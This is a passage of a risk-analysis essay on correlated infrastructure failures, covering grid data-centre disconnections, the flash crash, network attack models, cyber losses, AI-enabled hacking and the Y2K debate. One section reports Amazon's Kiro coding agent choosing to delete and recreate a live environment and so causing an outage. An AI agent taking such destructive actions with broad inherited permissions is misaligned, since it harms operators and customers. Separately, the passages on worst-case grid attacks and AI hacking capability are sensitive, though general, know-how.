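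On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure put another 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia out of service. Data centres with a demand of 2,970 MW switched to backup power. This raised the grid voltage, which caused others with a demand of 1,099 MW to disconnect too. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4%, the largest such loss in its history. Operators brought generation and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes.

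The second wave makes this a small cascade as well as a common-mode failure. Every 100 MW that disconnected at first caused another 37 MW to disconnect. That is well below the one-for-one ratio at which a cascade keeps growing, but the ratio could be higher on a grid with more data centres and less spare capacity to control voltage.

All three large Virginian losses exceed 850 MW, the size at which the fitted tail of North American blackouts begins. Whether they belong in that record is debatable, because the grid lost demand but the customers still had power. Three events are also far too few to fit a curve. The amount of connected demand is more informative. PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of large computing sites and expects up to 30,000 MW more by 2030 (PJM, 2026). The July loss equalled about 38% of the present total, and the same share of 40,000 MW would be about 15,000 MW. This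 figure is pessimistic, because new sites will not all be close enough to experience the same voltage dip, and it assumes that nobody changes the settings.

### How regulators responded

Regulators are trying to change those settings. EEPower reports that NERC issued a first alert in 2025 and found from the replies that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for data centres. In May 2026, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* set out seven actions. For example, planners should identify faults that could make many sites disconnect at once, and grid companies should install recorders to show how each site behaves during a disturbance. Companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but faced no penalty if they did not take the actions.

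On 16 July, six days before the largest event, FERC ordered NERC to submit the first mandatory standards by the end of 2026. PJM notes that these will not require sites to stay connected through brief voltage dips (ride-through). NERC plans to cover ride-through in 2027. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) reports that a NERC working group suggests using Texas's rules, which took effect in August, as the starting point.

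*NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM both sent proposals to FERC in November. PJM's proposal would require computing sites of 50 MW or more to ride through disturbances from January 2027, with an extra year for existing sites to comply. PJM says these rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centres had followed them.

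Wind and solar farms, which also used to disconnect during minor disturbances, offer a precedent for fixing this kind of problem. PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019, and according to Savalia, they eventually came under mandatory standards. The events of 2024 to 2026 could overstate the future risk from data centres if the new rules work, or understate it if computing demand grows faster than companies can replace equipment.

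### Decisions at machine speed

Data centres disconnect from the grid within a fraction of a second, so people can only deal with the consequences. Financial markets had a similar problem in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. According to the joint inquiry by the US securities and futures regulators, an investment company began at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that kept its sales at 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price.

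High-speed traders, who also used programs, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This increased the trading volume, so the first program sold even faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. Prices fell because almost nobody wanted to keep what they had bought.

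At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for some minutes, and some traded for a penny, but most were back near their earlier prices by 3 p.m. The programs followed simple rules and did not learn, so the crash is evidence about fast, coupled decisions in general and not about AI. It also shows that an automatic pause can stop a failure that people are too slow to stop. Other infrastructure can't always pause, because some systems, such as power grids, have to balance supply and demand continuously.

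AI agents have a much shorter record. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending on Amazon's cloud, failed for 13 hours in part of mainland China. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, engineers had allowed Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) adds that Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected.

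Amazon disputes that AI was the cause. It blames "misconfigured access controls", which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool or a manual change. It also says that the failure affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers asked about it. The two accounts are compatible if the agent made a destructive choice and a person had given it permission to carry it out. Amazon's remedy addresses the permissions by requiring a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems. A bound on the damage from an agent likewise depends more on what it has permission to change than on how often it makes mistakes.

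Early in 2026, Amazon's shopping business also examined its outages. A briefing note seen by the Financial Times described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each had widespread effects, and listed AI-assisted changes among the contributing factors. The website and app had recently failed for nearly six hours, which Amazon attributed to a faulty software release. The note did not identify the incidents, so it does not establish that AI helped cause that failure. Some engineers told the newspaper that job cuts had left them with more urgent incidents to handle, but Amazon denied that the cuts had increased outages. Amazon now requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

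### Failures without AI, and failures that combine

Most of the large outages of recent years, including the CrowdStrike crash, the Iberian blackout, Microsoft's email failure and Cloudflare's outage of February 2026, were not caused by an AI model's mistake. These cases are evidence against blaming AI for the present level of risk. They also show that shared software and fast automation can already cause systems to fail together, so an AI model that many companies install in the same way would add to an existing risk.

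Companies can reduce that danger by mixing suppliers, and the coding experiments suggest that most combinations would help. It is difficult to show that a particular combination is safe enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that when a system has to be extremely reliable, no experiment can justify assuming that its versions fail independently. By the rule of three, a company would need three billion tests without a joint failure to be confident that the rate is below one in a billion. The tests would also have to resemble the conditions in which the system will run.

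Of the three couplings (shared models, clustered locations and automated decisions), only the last two are known to have combined in operation, when clustered data centres followed similar rules and disconnected from the grid together. Experiments have firmly established that AI models share errors. An AI agent has probably contributed to at least one small outage, but only within a single company. It is still conjecture that one model's mistake could disable many organisations at once, or that all three couplings could act together.

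Backup power is one way these systems could fail together. Suppose a voltage dip makes a cluster of data centres switch to generators, and a shared fault then stops many of the generators. The AI models running there would go offline, along with the services that depend on them. If engineers elsewhere used the same models to diagnose faults, they would lose that help during the outage. Each step is plausible, but the probability of the whole sequence can't be estimated from an outage record that contains no example of it. Operators could still find out how many of the conditions for it exist by checking where their models run, which generators share a design, and whether staff can restore a service without AI.

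## Whether deliberate attacks break accident statistics

Accident statistics treat the location and timing of failures as random. An attacker chooses the target, the time and the combination of failures, and can change plans after seeing the defences. For example, if a payment service and its backup have independent faults, they will rarely be down together by accident, but an attacker who learns when engineers will be repairing the backup can take down the main service that day. Until then, the outage record would look the same whether or not the attacker existed.

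### Random and targeted loss

The difference is largest in networks with a central hub. Suppose nine banks pay each other through one clearing centre and have no other links. If one of the ten sites fails at random, nine times in ten it is a bank, and only that bank stops paying. One time in ten it is the centre, and all nine stop. The average loss is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 banks

An attacker who can disable one site will choose the central one and stop nine banks. If the banks were connected in a ring instead, so that payments could travel in either direction, losing any one site would stop only one bank, and an attacker would do no more damage than a random failure.

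A second clearing centre, also linked to every bank, helps more against accidents than against attacks. With two centres, no single failure can stop more than one bank. If two of the eleven sites fail at random, both are centres only one time in 55, but an attacker who can disable two sites will choose both centres.

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared random failures with deliberate attacks on artificial networks of 10,000 nodes. In one type of network, most nodes had about the same number of links. In the other, called scale-free, most nodes had few links and a small number had very many. Removing 5% of the nodes at random from the scale-free network left the average distance between the remaining nodes unchanged, but removing the best-connected 5% doubled it. In the first type, there was no substantial difference between removing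 nodes at random and removing the best-connected ones.

The researchers also used a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes. Removing a random 2.5% of the nodes did not change the average distance between nodes, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it, and removing about 3% this way broke the network into fragments. The map is more than 25 years old, so these percentages may no longer hold. Even so, a network with hubs can have an excellent record of surviving accidents and still break up under attack.

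Power grids are harder to judge from a map, because electricity spreads over all available lines. If a line fails, its load may shift to distant lines. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, simulated cascades in 40 areas of the eastern US grid, each with between 336 and 1,473 nodes. Losing ten nodes, at most 3% of an area's total, blacked out 20% of demand on average when the nodes were random and 72% when they were well chosen.

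Targeted loss was therefore worse in the physical model too, but the map predicted the size of a particular blackout poorly. The correlation between lost connections and blackout size was only 0.48, and many disturbances that barely affected the connections caused very large blackouts. The measures also ranked the most important nodes differently, so a company that relied on a map could protect the wrong substations.

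### The attacker and the operator

Engineers can calculate the worst attack on a grid without any record of attacks if they specify what the attacker is able to do. Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2004), in *Analysis of Electric Grid Security Under Terrorist Threat*, treat the problem as a contest. The attacker disables some components, and the operator then reroutes power to keep as many customers supplied as possible. In simplified form, the result is

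worst unserved load = max over a in A of [ min over r in R(a) of U(r) ]

Here a is an attack plan, and A is the set of plans the attacker has the resources to carry out. R(a) is the set of responses available to the operator after that attack, and U(r) is the demand left unserved by a response r. The attacker chooses a to maximise unserved demand, knowing that the operator will then choose r to minimise it.

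For example, suppose a city needs 100 MW and has three lines that can carry 60, 50 and 40 MW.

| Lines lost | Average unserved load if chance picks the lines | Unserved load if an attacker picks them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 MW | 10 MW |
| 2 | 50 MW | 60 MW |
| 3 | 100 MW | 100 MW |

The last column is the maximum for an attacker with stated resources. It does not include a probability, and it rises from 10 MW to 60 MW if the attacker can disable two lines instead of one.

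Salmeron and colleagues applied the method to a standard test grid with 2,850 MW of demand. One of the worst plans they found for a small group of attackers cut off 1,373 MW, or 48% of demand. When they included repair times, a different plan did more harm, leaving 557,712 megawatt-hours undelivered, or about eight days of the grid's entire demand. Making two substations invulnerable reduced the worst loss they could find to 272,160 megawatt-hours.

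These figures could be too low. The search method didn't guarantee finding the worst plan, and the model left out cascades immediately after the attack. It also assumed that the grid's control software was secure. If operators came to depend on an AI system and the attacker also disabled it, they would have fewer ways to respond and the maximum would rise.

Later work addresses some of these problems. In *Worst-Case Interdiction Analysis of Large-Scale Electric Power Grids*, Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2009) describe a method that finds the most damaging attack on a large grid if an assumption they checked only by experiment holds. Assuming an all-powerful attacker can make the bound needlessly high, so *Credible Interdiction for Transmission Systems* (2019) limits the attacker to, for instance, components that are close together. *Exact and Heuristic Approaches for the Stochastic N-k Interdiction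 in Power Grids* (2024) allows for uncertainty about which components an attack will disable and looks for the attack plan with the worst average result. *A Decoupled Approach for Modeling N-k Interdiction with Induced Failures* (2026) still starts from the same contest between attacker and operator.

### Estimates that an attacker can exploit

Planners often want a probability as well as a maximum. The US Department of Homeland Security has estimated terrorism risk by multiplying together the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the harm it would do. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended such estimates in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (2010), arguing that probabilities of attack do not differ fundamentally from those of natural disasters or engineering failures.

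Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that an attacker may react to the estimate. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. If the attacker avoids the top two because they will be well defended, and the bottom two because they would probably fail, the third becomes the most likely and the ranking is wrong because the attacker reacted to it. If the attacker instead chooses whichever attack the experts ranked first, even a random ranking will correctly predict the attack.

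Keeping the estimate secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker can still learn things the defender does not know. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can spend the whole budget on one attack, reducing its deaths to 100,000, or split the budget, reducing the deaths from either attack to 200,000. A defender using ordinary risk assessment expects B and spends the whole budget on it. But suppose the attacker can find out whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 576,000.

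A long record of attacks can also lead to the wrong conclusion. Brown and Cox invented the following figures for how many attacks of each type succeeded.

| Attackers | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A defender who knows only the totals would strengthen the defences against type A. But type B is easier for both groups. It looks harder only because the elite attackers rarely tried it. If the new defences pushed everyone to type B and each group kept its success rate on type B, the share of attacks that succeed would rise from 29% to 49%.

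Barry Ezell and Andrew Collins objected in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that the alternative methods would work on real problems. They also cited a US military system for predicting crises, with targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot allow for knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general rule. They quoted an evaluation of the crisis system, which found that a simple model could come close to the targets by predicting that whatever had happened recently would continue, but such a model misses the start of every new conflict.

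Brown and Cox are right that the formula can fail, but their examples do not show how often it fails. In the example with two attacks, the ordinary method gives the right answer if the attacker can learn little through research. Brown and Cox also use probabilities themselves to compare defences across everything the attacker might know. They advise choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad, and spending more on helping infrastructure withstand and recover from damage of any kind.

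### NotPetya, Ukraine and the Gulf

In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military, and a White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion. The attack deliberately caused a common-mode failure. Many victims had little to do with the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, so even the attackers may not have foreseen how far the malware would spread.

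In December 2015, hackers attacked Ukraine's power grid and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff restored the supply within about six hours, partly by operating equipment by hand. A second cyberattack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Since October 2022, Russian missiles and drones have repeatedly left millions of Ukrainians without power. Nobody could have predicted the size of these later blackouts by fitting a curve to the two cyberattacks, because the blackouts resulted from a decision to wage a much larger war.

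Something similar happened to cloud computing in March 2026, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports Amazon's statement that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reports that about 60 services were affected. Amazon warned that the physical damage would slow recovery, and Haranas reports that water used to fight fires added to the damage. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) describes a second disruption in Bahrain later that month.

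bne IntelliNews' *Amazon Web Services faces power outages in UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that two of Amazon's separate zones in the Emirates were without power at once. Planners can reasonably treat zones as independent when they estimate the risk from cable faults, but not in a military campaign. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, points out that data centres have addresses, which a drone can hit. The outage did stay within the region, and customers could move their work to data centres elsewhere.

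### Heavy tails in cyber losses

Despite these surprises, the sizes of ordinary cyber losses follow a fairly regular pattern. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) found a tail index α of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of people whose personal details each data breach exposed. The index stayed the same while losses grew rapidly until mid-2006, and it did not vary between kinds of organisation.

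Later research on the cost of cyber incidents found similar slopes. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites values of α between 0.6 and 0.7. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) concluded that losses from 2008 to 2020 had tails too heavy for a finite average in most business sectors, which could make the risk uninsurable. With α = 0.7, a loss ten times larger is only five times rarer, compared with about ten times rarer for blackouts in the western North American grid.

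These studies measure stolen records and money, not interrupted services, so they do not give a slope for outages. They do show that attack statistics can be stable even when attackers adapt, provided an analyst combines many attackers and victims. Wars are deliberate too, and their sizes have also followed a heavy-tailed curve for nearly two centuries.

Maillart and Sornette also found that the largest possible breach grows with the size of the organisation raised to the power 1.3. An organisation ten times larger therefore has a worst case about 20 times larger. If one company took over the data of ten equal competitors, its worst breach would be about twice as large as the worst breaches of all ten combined. An analyst can foresee that kind of concentration and raise the estimated maximum before anyone attacks.

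### What AI changes

AI may make skilled attacks cheaper and more common. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests and found that the model was about 7 months ahead of the previous trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months). Most of the tests measured how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

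It was less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws. At 21 organisations, most of them presumably using it, the number of serious flaws on public record in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, so more searching could explain much of the rise. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

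Tests of complete attacks gave mixed results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. According to Epoch AI, the model completed one of these simulations in three of ten attempts, and every other model had failed all ten. But Quinn reported that the institute could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the spring results probably understate what attackers could do with the best current ones.

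In August, more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects such attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*).

AI can expose a weakness that many systems share. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes a British official who confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in current use. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, although *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie,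 2026) reported that US agencies disagreed about the urgency.

The weaknesses had always existed, so years of safe use showed only that attackers had not found them or had not visibly used them, not that the algorithms were sound. The rule of three does not help here because the yearly chance of an attack is not constant. It can rise sharply on the day someone discovers a flaw, and for everyone who uses the algorithm at once. The remedy is to replace the algorithms with newer standards that rest on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to finish moving their systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

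### Why attacks have often done less than people feared

Accidents still cause most large outages. Haranas attributes the major cloud failures of 2026 mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. The worst blackouts in North America and western Europe were also accidents, although the grids there have been exposed to sabotage for decades.

One reason for the low rate of attacks is motive. Criminals usually want money, and a victim that has collapsed cannot pay. Governments may fear retaliation. According to the National Academies' *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012), terrorists could cause blackouts of unprecedented length and extent in the United States, but such an attack would not immediately kill many people and would probably be less dramatic than those of September 2001. A low attack rate that depends on motive can rise quickly, as it did for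 the data centres in the Gulf.

Fast recovery also limits the harm. Ukrainian staff restored power within hours of the 2015 attack, and after NotPetya, Maersk rebuilt most of its computer network in about ten days. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bolstering the Security of the Electric Power System* argues that since nobody can protect every transmission tower, engineers should design grids that keep working after losing some of them. Such designs also protect against accidents, so a company can justify their cost without knowing the probability of an attack.

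Defenders can use the same AI tools as attackers, and often get them earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses before releasing the models, reported them to the US government and restricted access to the details. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described two earlier AI-assisted attacks on cryptographic algorithms that affected no system in use. The August letter also argued that AI was helping defenders fix weaknesses that had built up for years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

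This advantage depends on how quickly organisations install fixes. Epoch AI expects that if models like Mythos became widely available, patching would have to be much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. A hospital or water company with old equipment may need months to install a patch that a software company could install in a day, and hurried patches can also cause outages.

### How long an attack record stays useful

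Records of cyber losses can support a short-term bound on ordinary losses across many organisations. An insurer that renews its contracts every year needs the slope of the loss distribution to hold only for that year, and can recalculate it as new losses come in. The bound is weaker for a single power grid or cloud provider, which may face one determined opponent instead of thousands of unrelated ones.

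The record is much less informative about the worst attacks. Suppose attackers' tools improve so much each year that records from earlier years are no longer relevant. By the rule of three, a year without such an attack shows only, with 95% confidence, that a company suffers fewer than three a year on average. Pooling the records of many companies does not help if they all rely on the same vulnerable algorithm.

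Insurers therefore turn to attack scenarios, and engineers can calculate the most damage an attacker with given resources could cause. That estimate is valid only until the network changes or attackers become more capable, so a planner should recalculate it when, for example, a company closes a backup site or a new AI model lets a small group carry out attacks that used to require a government.

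## What the year 2000 computer problem shows about predicting unprecedented failures

In the late 1990s, governments and companies had to prepare for a computer failure unlike anything in their outage records. Many computers stored only the last two digits of each year, so they might mistake 2000 for 1900. Organisations around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the problem, known as Y2K or the millennium bug, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was always small.

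### A fault in the date

Storage was expensive in the 1960s, so programmers stored only the last two digits of each year. Most of them did not expect their programs to last until 2000. For someone born in 1960, subtracting two-digit years gives the correct age of 39 in 1999 (99 − 60), but −60 in 2000 (00 − 60). Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, describes an early case from 1992, when a 104-year-old American received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds because her record gave her year of birth as "88".

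The year 2000 bug could cause a common-mode failure across many unrelated systems within a few hours, whereas most bugs appear at different times in different systems. Backups might not help. Thomas quotes a 1999 warning that the backup for an industrial controller has a similar design and would fail too. Governments also feared cascading failures, because power and telephone networks depend on each other. Chips inside lifts, pumps and other machines were another worry, because many contained clocks that the machines' owners did not know about.

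Forecasters had no past record to use in predicting the effects of the year 2000 problem. In a Commerce Department study, *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, Brown and Campbell (1999) found no close historical analogies and no data from similar transitions. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999) said it could not predict what would happen because "the data simply does not exist".

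### What forecasters expected

The best-known forecast came from Edward Yardeni, chief economist at Deutsche Bank Securities. In July 1998 he put the chance of a serious recession at 70% (American Banker, *Deutsche Bank Economist Sees 70% Chance Year-2000 Glitch Will Cause*, 1998). He warned that it might be as severe as the oil-shock downturn of the 1970s (American Banker, *Economist Warns of Recession from Year-2000 Bug*). He thought US output could fall by 5% over one to two years, partly because banks might stop lending to companies whose computers could fail.

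Yardeni's 70% forecast of a recession was a judgement, since there were no earlier events of this kind to count. On 3 January 2000 he said that a recession now looked unlikely, according to IndustryWeek's *Economist Yardeni Concedes Y2K-Related Recession Unlikely* (2000). One outcome can't prove a 70% forecast wrong, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten.

The research company Gartner had more data, with a model that used quarterly figures from more than 15,000 organisations in 87 countries, according to a 1999 U.S. Senate report. Gartner expected failures to be spread over several years, with only about 10% in the two weeks after 1 January, an estimate carried in Route Fifty's *Beat the Clock* (1999). According to the Senate report, it also predicted a better than 66% chance of at least one critical failure in food processing, and the same in farming. Those predictions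 are consistent with a low risk at each firm. In an industry of 1,000 independent firms, a chance of failure of about one in 900 at each firm would be enough to produce a 66% chance of at least one failure.

Forrester, another research company, went further and predicted that 300 of the world's largest corporations would have serious failures in critical systems, according to Archives of IT. Norvig quotes the software author Ed Yourdon, who wrote in March 1998 that the US government would fail on 1 January 2000. Yourdon softened this view in October 1999. A month later, Brown and Campbell correctly forecast that the effect on US economic growth would be transient at most.

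### Spending, and what failed

Brown and Campbell put American spending on the year 2000 problem at about $100 billion, or $365 per resident. The Senate committee's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) lists higher estimates of $134 billion and $150 billion to $225 billion. Worldwide estimates range from $320 billion to $500 billion, and the highest came from a *Newsweek* journalist. Any total depends on what it includes. For example, many companies replaced old computers instead of repairing them, and would have replaced some within a few years anyway.

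The Senate committee found that organisations had reported hundreds of problems by the end of February 2000, but no serious disruption. A bank fault caused a one-day delay to $50 million in payments from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Wind-shear alarms failed at several airports. The Pentagon could not process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. Thomas attributes this to a faulty Y2K repair.

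One of the most harmful failures was discovered later. From January 2000, a program used in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Some women at high risk learned too late that they had needed further tests. The program kept running, so a log of outages would not have included the error.

The official record is also incomplete. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries reported no incidents to an international monitoring website, although reliable news services had reported incidents in those countries. Companies and governments had no incentive to publicise problems they could fix quietly.

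### The case that most of the money was wasted

In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argues that most organisations should have waited for programs to fail and then repaired them, a policy called "fix on failure". The exceptions were a few critical systems that had to run continuously. The main evidence is that places with little preparation had little trouble. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Poorer countries and much of eastern Europe did almost nothing. Many small businesses and schools were also unprepared, but had few problems when they reopened in January.

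Quiggin, an economist, thinks incentives explain the overspending. A manager who recommended waiting would take the blame for any failure, while nobody would blame a manager for unnecessary repairs. The threat of lawsuits strengthened this incentive in the United States and other English-speaking countries, which prepared the most.

Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting programs were already handling the new dates. Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would happen in 1999. Quiggin knew of no reports of failures in critical systems and concluded that the best estimate of such failures in 2000 was zero, even if nobody made any more repairs.

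Zero is a reasonable best estimate, but it is not an upper limit. By the rule of three, a year with no critical failures shows, with 95% confidence, that the expected number was below three. If 65% of failures were still to come, the limit on the rest is

3 × 65 / 35 ≈ 5.6

or about six critical failures. A planner who expected none would prepare very differently from one who had to allow for six. A single critical failure could also range from a brief stoppage at one factory to the loss of a national payment system, so a limit on the number is not a limit on the harm.

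The count of zero is doubtful. In December 1999, card terminals supplied by the bank HSBC rejected valid cards at thousands of British shops because the terminals checked dates four working days ahead. If that counts as one critical failure, the limit for later failures rises to about nine. ESJ's *62% of Major Firms Doubt Full Year 2000 Compliance* (1999) reports a survey in which 2% of major American firms had already suffered business disruptions from Y2K.

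The calculation also assumes that later failures would resemble the earlier ones. Brown and Campbell point out that early errors often affected forecasting and scheduling, which a business can do without for a while. They expected most faulty chips in machinery to fail at the date change, so the small number of failures in 1999 was weak evidence about how many chips would fail.

Tests provided better evidence. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2% to 3% of these chips to fail, but by the last quarter of 1999 testing had lowered the estimate to 0.001%. Thomas mentions an oil company with more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. For 40,000 chips, expected failures would have fallen from around 1,000 to less than one.

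The earlier repairs may be the reason 2000 was quiet, so the quiet year does not show that they were unnecessary, even if Quiggin was right about 2000. His argument supports stopping the repairs in mid-1999, when American organisations were spending about $30 billion a year. Stopping then would have saved roughly $15 billion of the $100 billion.

### The case that repairs prevented a disaster

Thomas, who led international Y2K services at the consultancy Deloitte, lists many faults that engineers found in time. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear operator set its computers' clocks forward to 1 January 2000, and the reactor shut down. When the carmaker Chrysler did the same at a factory in 1997, the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving.

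Engineers at the food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. Kraft considered all of them critical, because if one failed, the company would have to stop production and might have to destroy the food. Only 83 used dates, and about three of those had a fault, so more than 99% of the controllers needed no repair. Testing them all was still worthwhile, because nobody could have known in advance which ones were faulty.

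Thomas also argues that countries and companies that started late benefited from other people's work. Early customers pressed suppliers to correct their products, and the corrected versions were available to everyone. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up under the United Nations with World Bank funding, reported that the cost of repairing a line of business software also fell, from $1–2 in 1996 to a few cents by the end.

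Italy was therefore better prepared than it seemed. Thomas cites the centre's figures for 1999 spending, which were $97 per telephone line in Italy and $195 in the United States. Telephone lines were used as a rough measure of how many computers each country had. Italy had spent about half as much per line, at a time when each dollar bought more repairs. Guenier adds in *Y2K aftermath* (2000) that large Italian and Spanish companies took the problem seriously even though their governments said little in public.

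Quiggin replied to the argument that latecomers benefited from earlier repairs elsewhere by noting that if engineers had to check vast numbers of individual devices, work in America could not have protected Italy. This is a good objection for machinery, but a weaker one for packaged software, where one repair serves every customer. He also asked why Australia did not wait and copy others, as Italy had. Australia could perhaps have done so, but if every country had waited, no one would have paid for the first repairs.

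One American case supports both sides. In January 2000, some shops that had not installed a free update to their card-payment software charged customers more than once for the same purchase. The update evidently prevented a real fault, but the shops without it could correct the duplicate charges afterwards.

The US President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion argued that many failures went unnoticed. Quiggin quotes its final report, which says that more than 70% of companies surveyed before the date change had already had Y2K glitches, although the public had heard about almost none of them. The council used this to help explain why small firms had reported so few problems, while Quiggin concludes from it that "fix on failure", or repairing systems only after they fail, worked.

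### Why the dispute is still open

Successful prevention removes the evidence that it was necessary, a difficulty often called the prevention paradox. Suppose January 2000 had a 90% chance of being quiet if the threat was serious and repairs were made, and a 99% chance if the threat was minor. Someone who had thought the two equally likely would raise the probability of a minor threat only from 50% to 52% after a quiet January.

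To settle the matter, researchers would need to know what would have happened without repairs, but too few critical systems went unrepaired to provide much of a comparison. The White House's *11th Quarterly Report* (1999) counted 6,167 critical federal systems that were ready in December and eight that were not.

Countries and small firms that did little to prepare are a better comparison, but shared repairs distort it. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same accounting program, and 100 of them persuade the supplier to repair it. The supplier sends the new version to everyone, and no firm has a failure. The 100 firms then do no better than the other 900, even though their efforts protected all 1,000.

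Estimates of how much of the Y2K money was well spent are guesses. In Slate, the information systems professor Leon Kappelman put the share at 80% to 90%. *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice*, in Communications of the ACM, suggests 99%. Slate found no official or academic inquiry into the question after the Senate committee closed. Many of the people who judged the effort had worked on it, while Quiggin had publicly predicted in 1999 that little would happen.

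Looking back after 25 years, Quiggin accepts in *Y2K* that critical systems with exact timing needed repairs. Thomas accepts that suppliers and consultants somewhat exaggerated the threat. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about routine business software and the many devices that turned out to be harmless.

Guenier, who ran a British organisation that raised awareness of Y2K, compares the spending to fire insurance, which isn't wasted if the house doesn't burn down. Whether insurance is worth buying depends on its price and the probability of a fire. The United States then produced nearly $10 trillion of goods and services a year, so Yardeni's 5% fall would have cost almost $500 billion. If that was the only harm to avoid, spending $100 billion had to lower the chance of such a fall by at least 20 percentage points to be worthwhile. Nobody had data to show whether it did. Guenier also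 notes that insurers refused to cover Y2K except on near-impossible terms, and could have made a lot of money if they had covered it. Their refusal showed that they were uncertain, not that losses would be large, and the same may be true of insurers that now exclude AI.

Companies could have collected better evidence at the time. Before repairing its programs, each company could have tested copies of a random sample with the computer's clock set forward, and recorded how many failed, how badly, and how long each took to repair. The pooled results would have shown roughly how much it would cost to repair programs only after they failed, but not whether failures would spread between companies.

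### Lessons for AI

The more accurate Y2K forecasts relied on tests and early failures. Brown and Campbell, for example, were reassured because most firms had already had Y2K errors and corrected them quickly. Yardeni relied more on the connections between companies and how little they had disclosed. The cooperation centre found that national officials in charge of repairs almost always predicted the outcome better than outsiders. The centre and Thomas both concluded that infrastructure was more resilient to local failures than people had feared.

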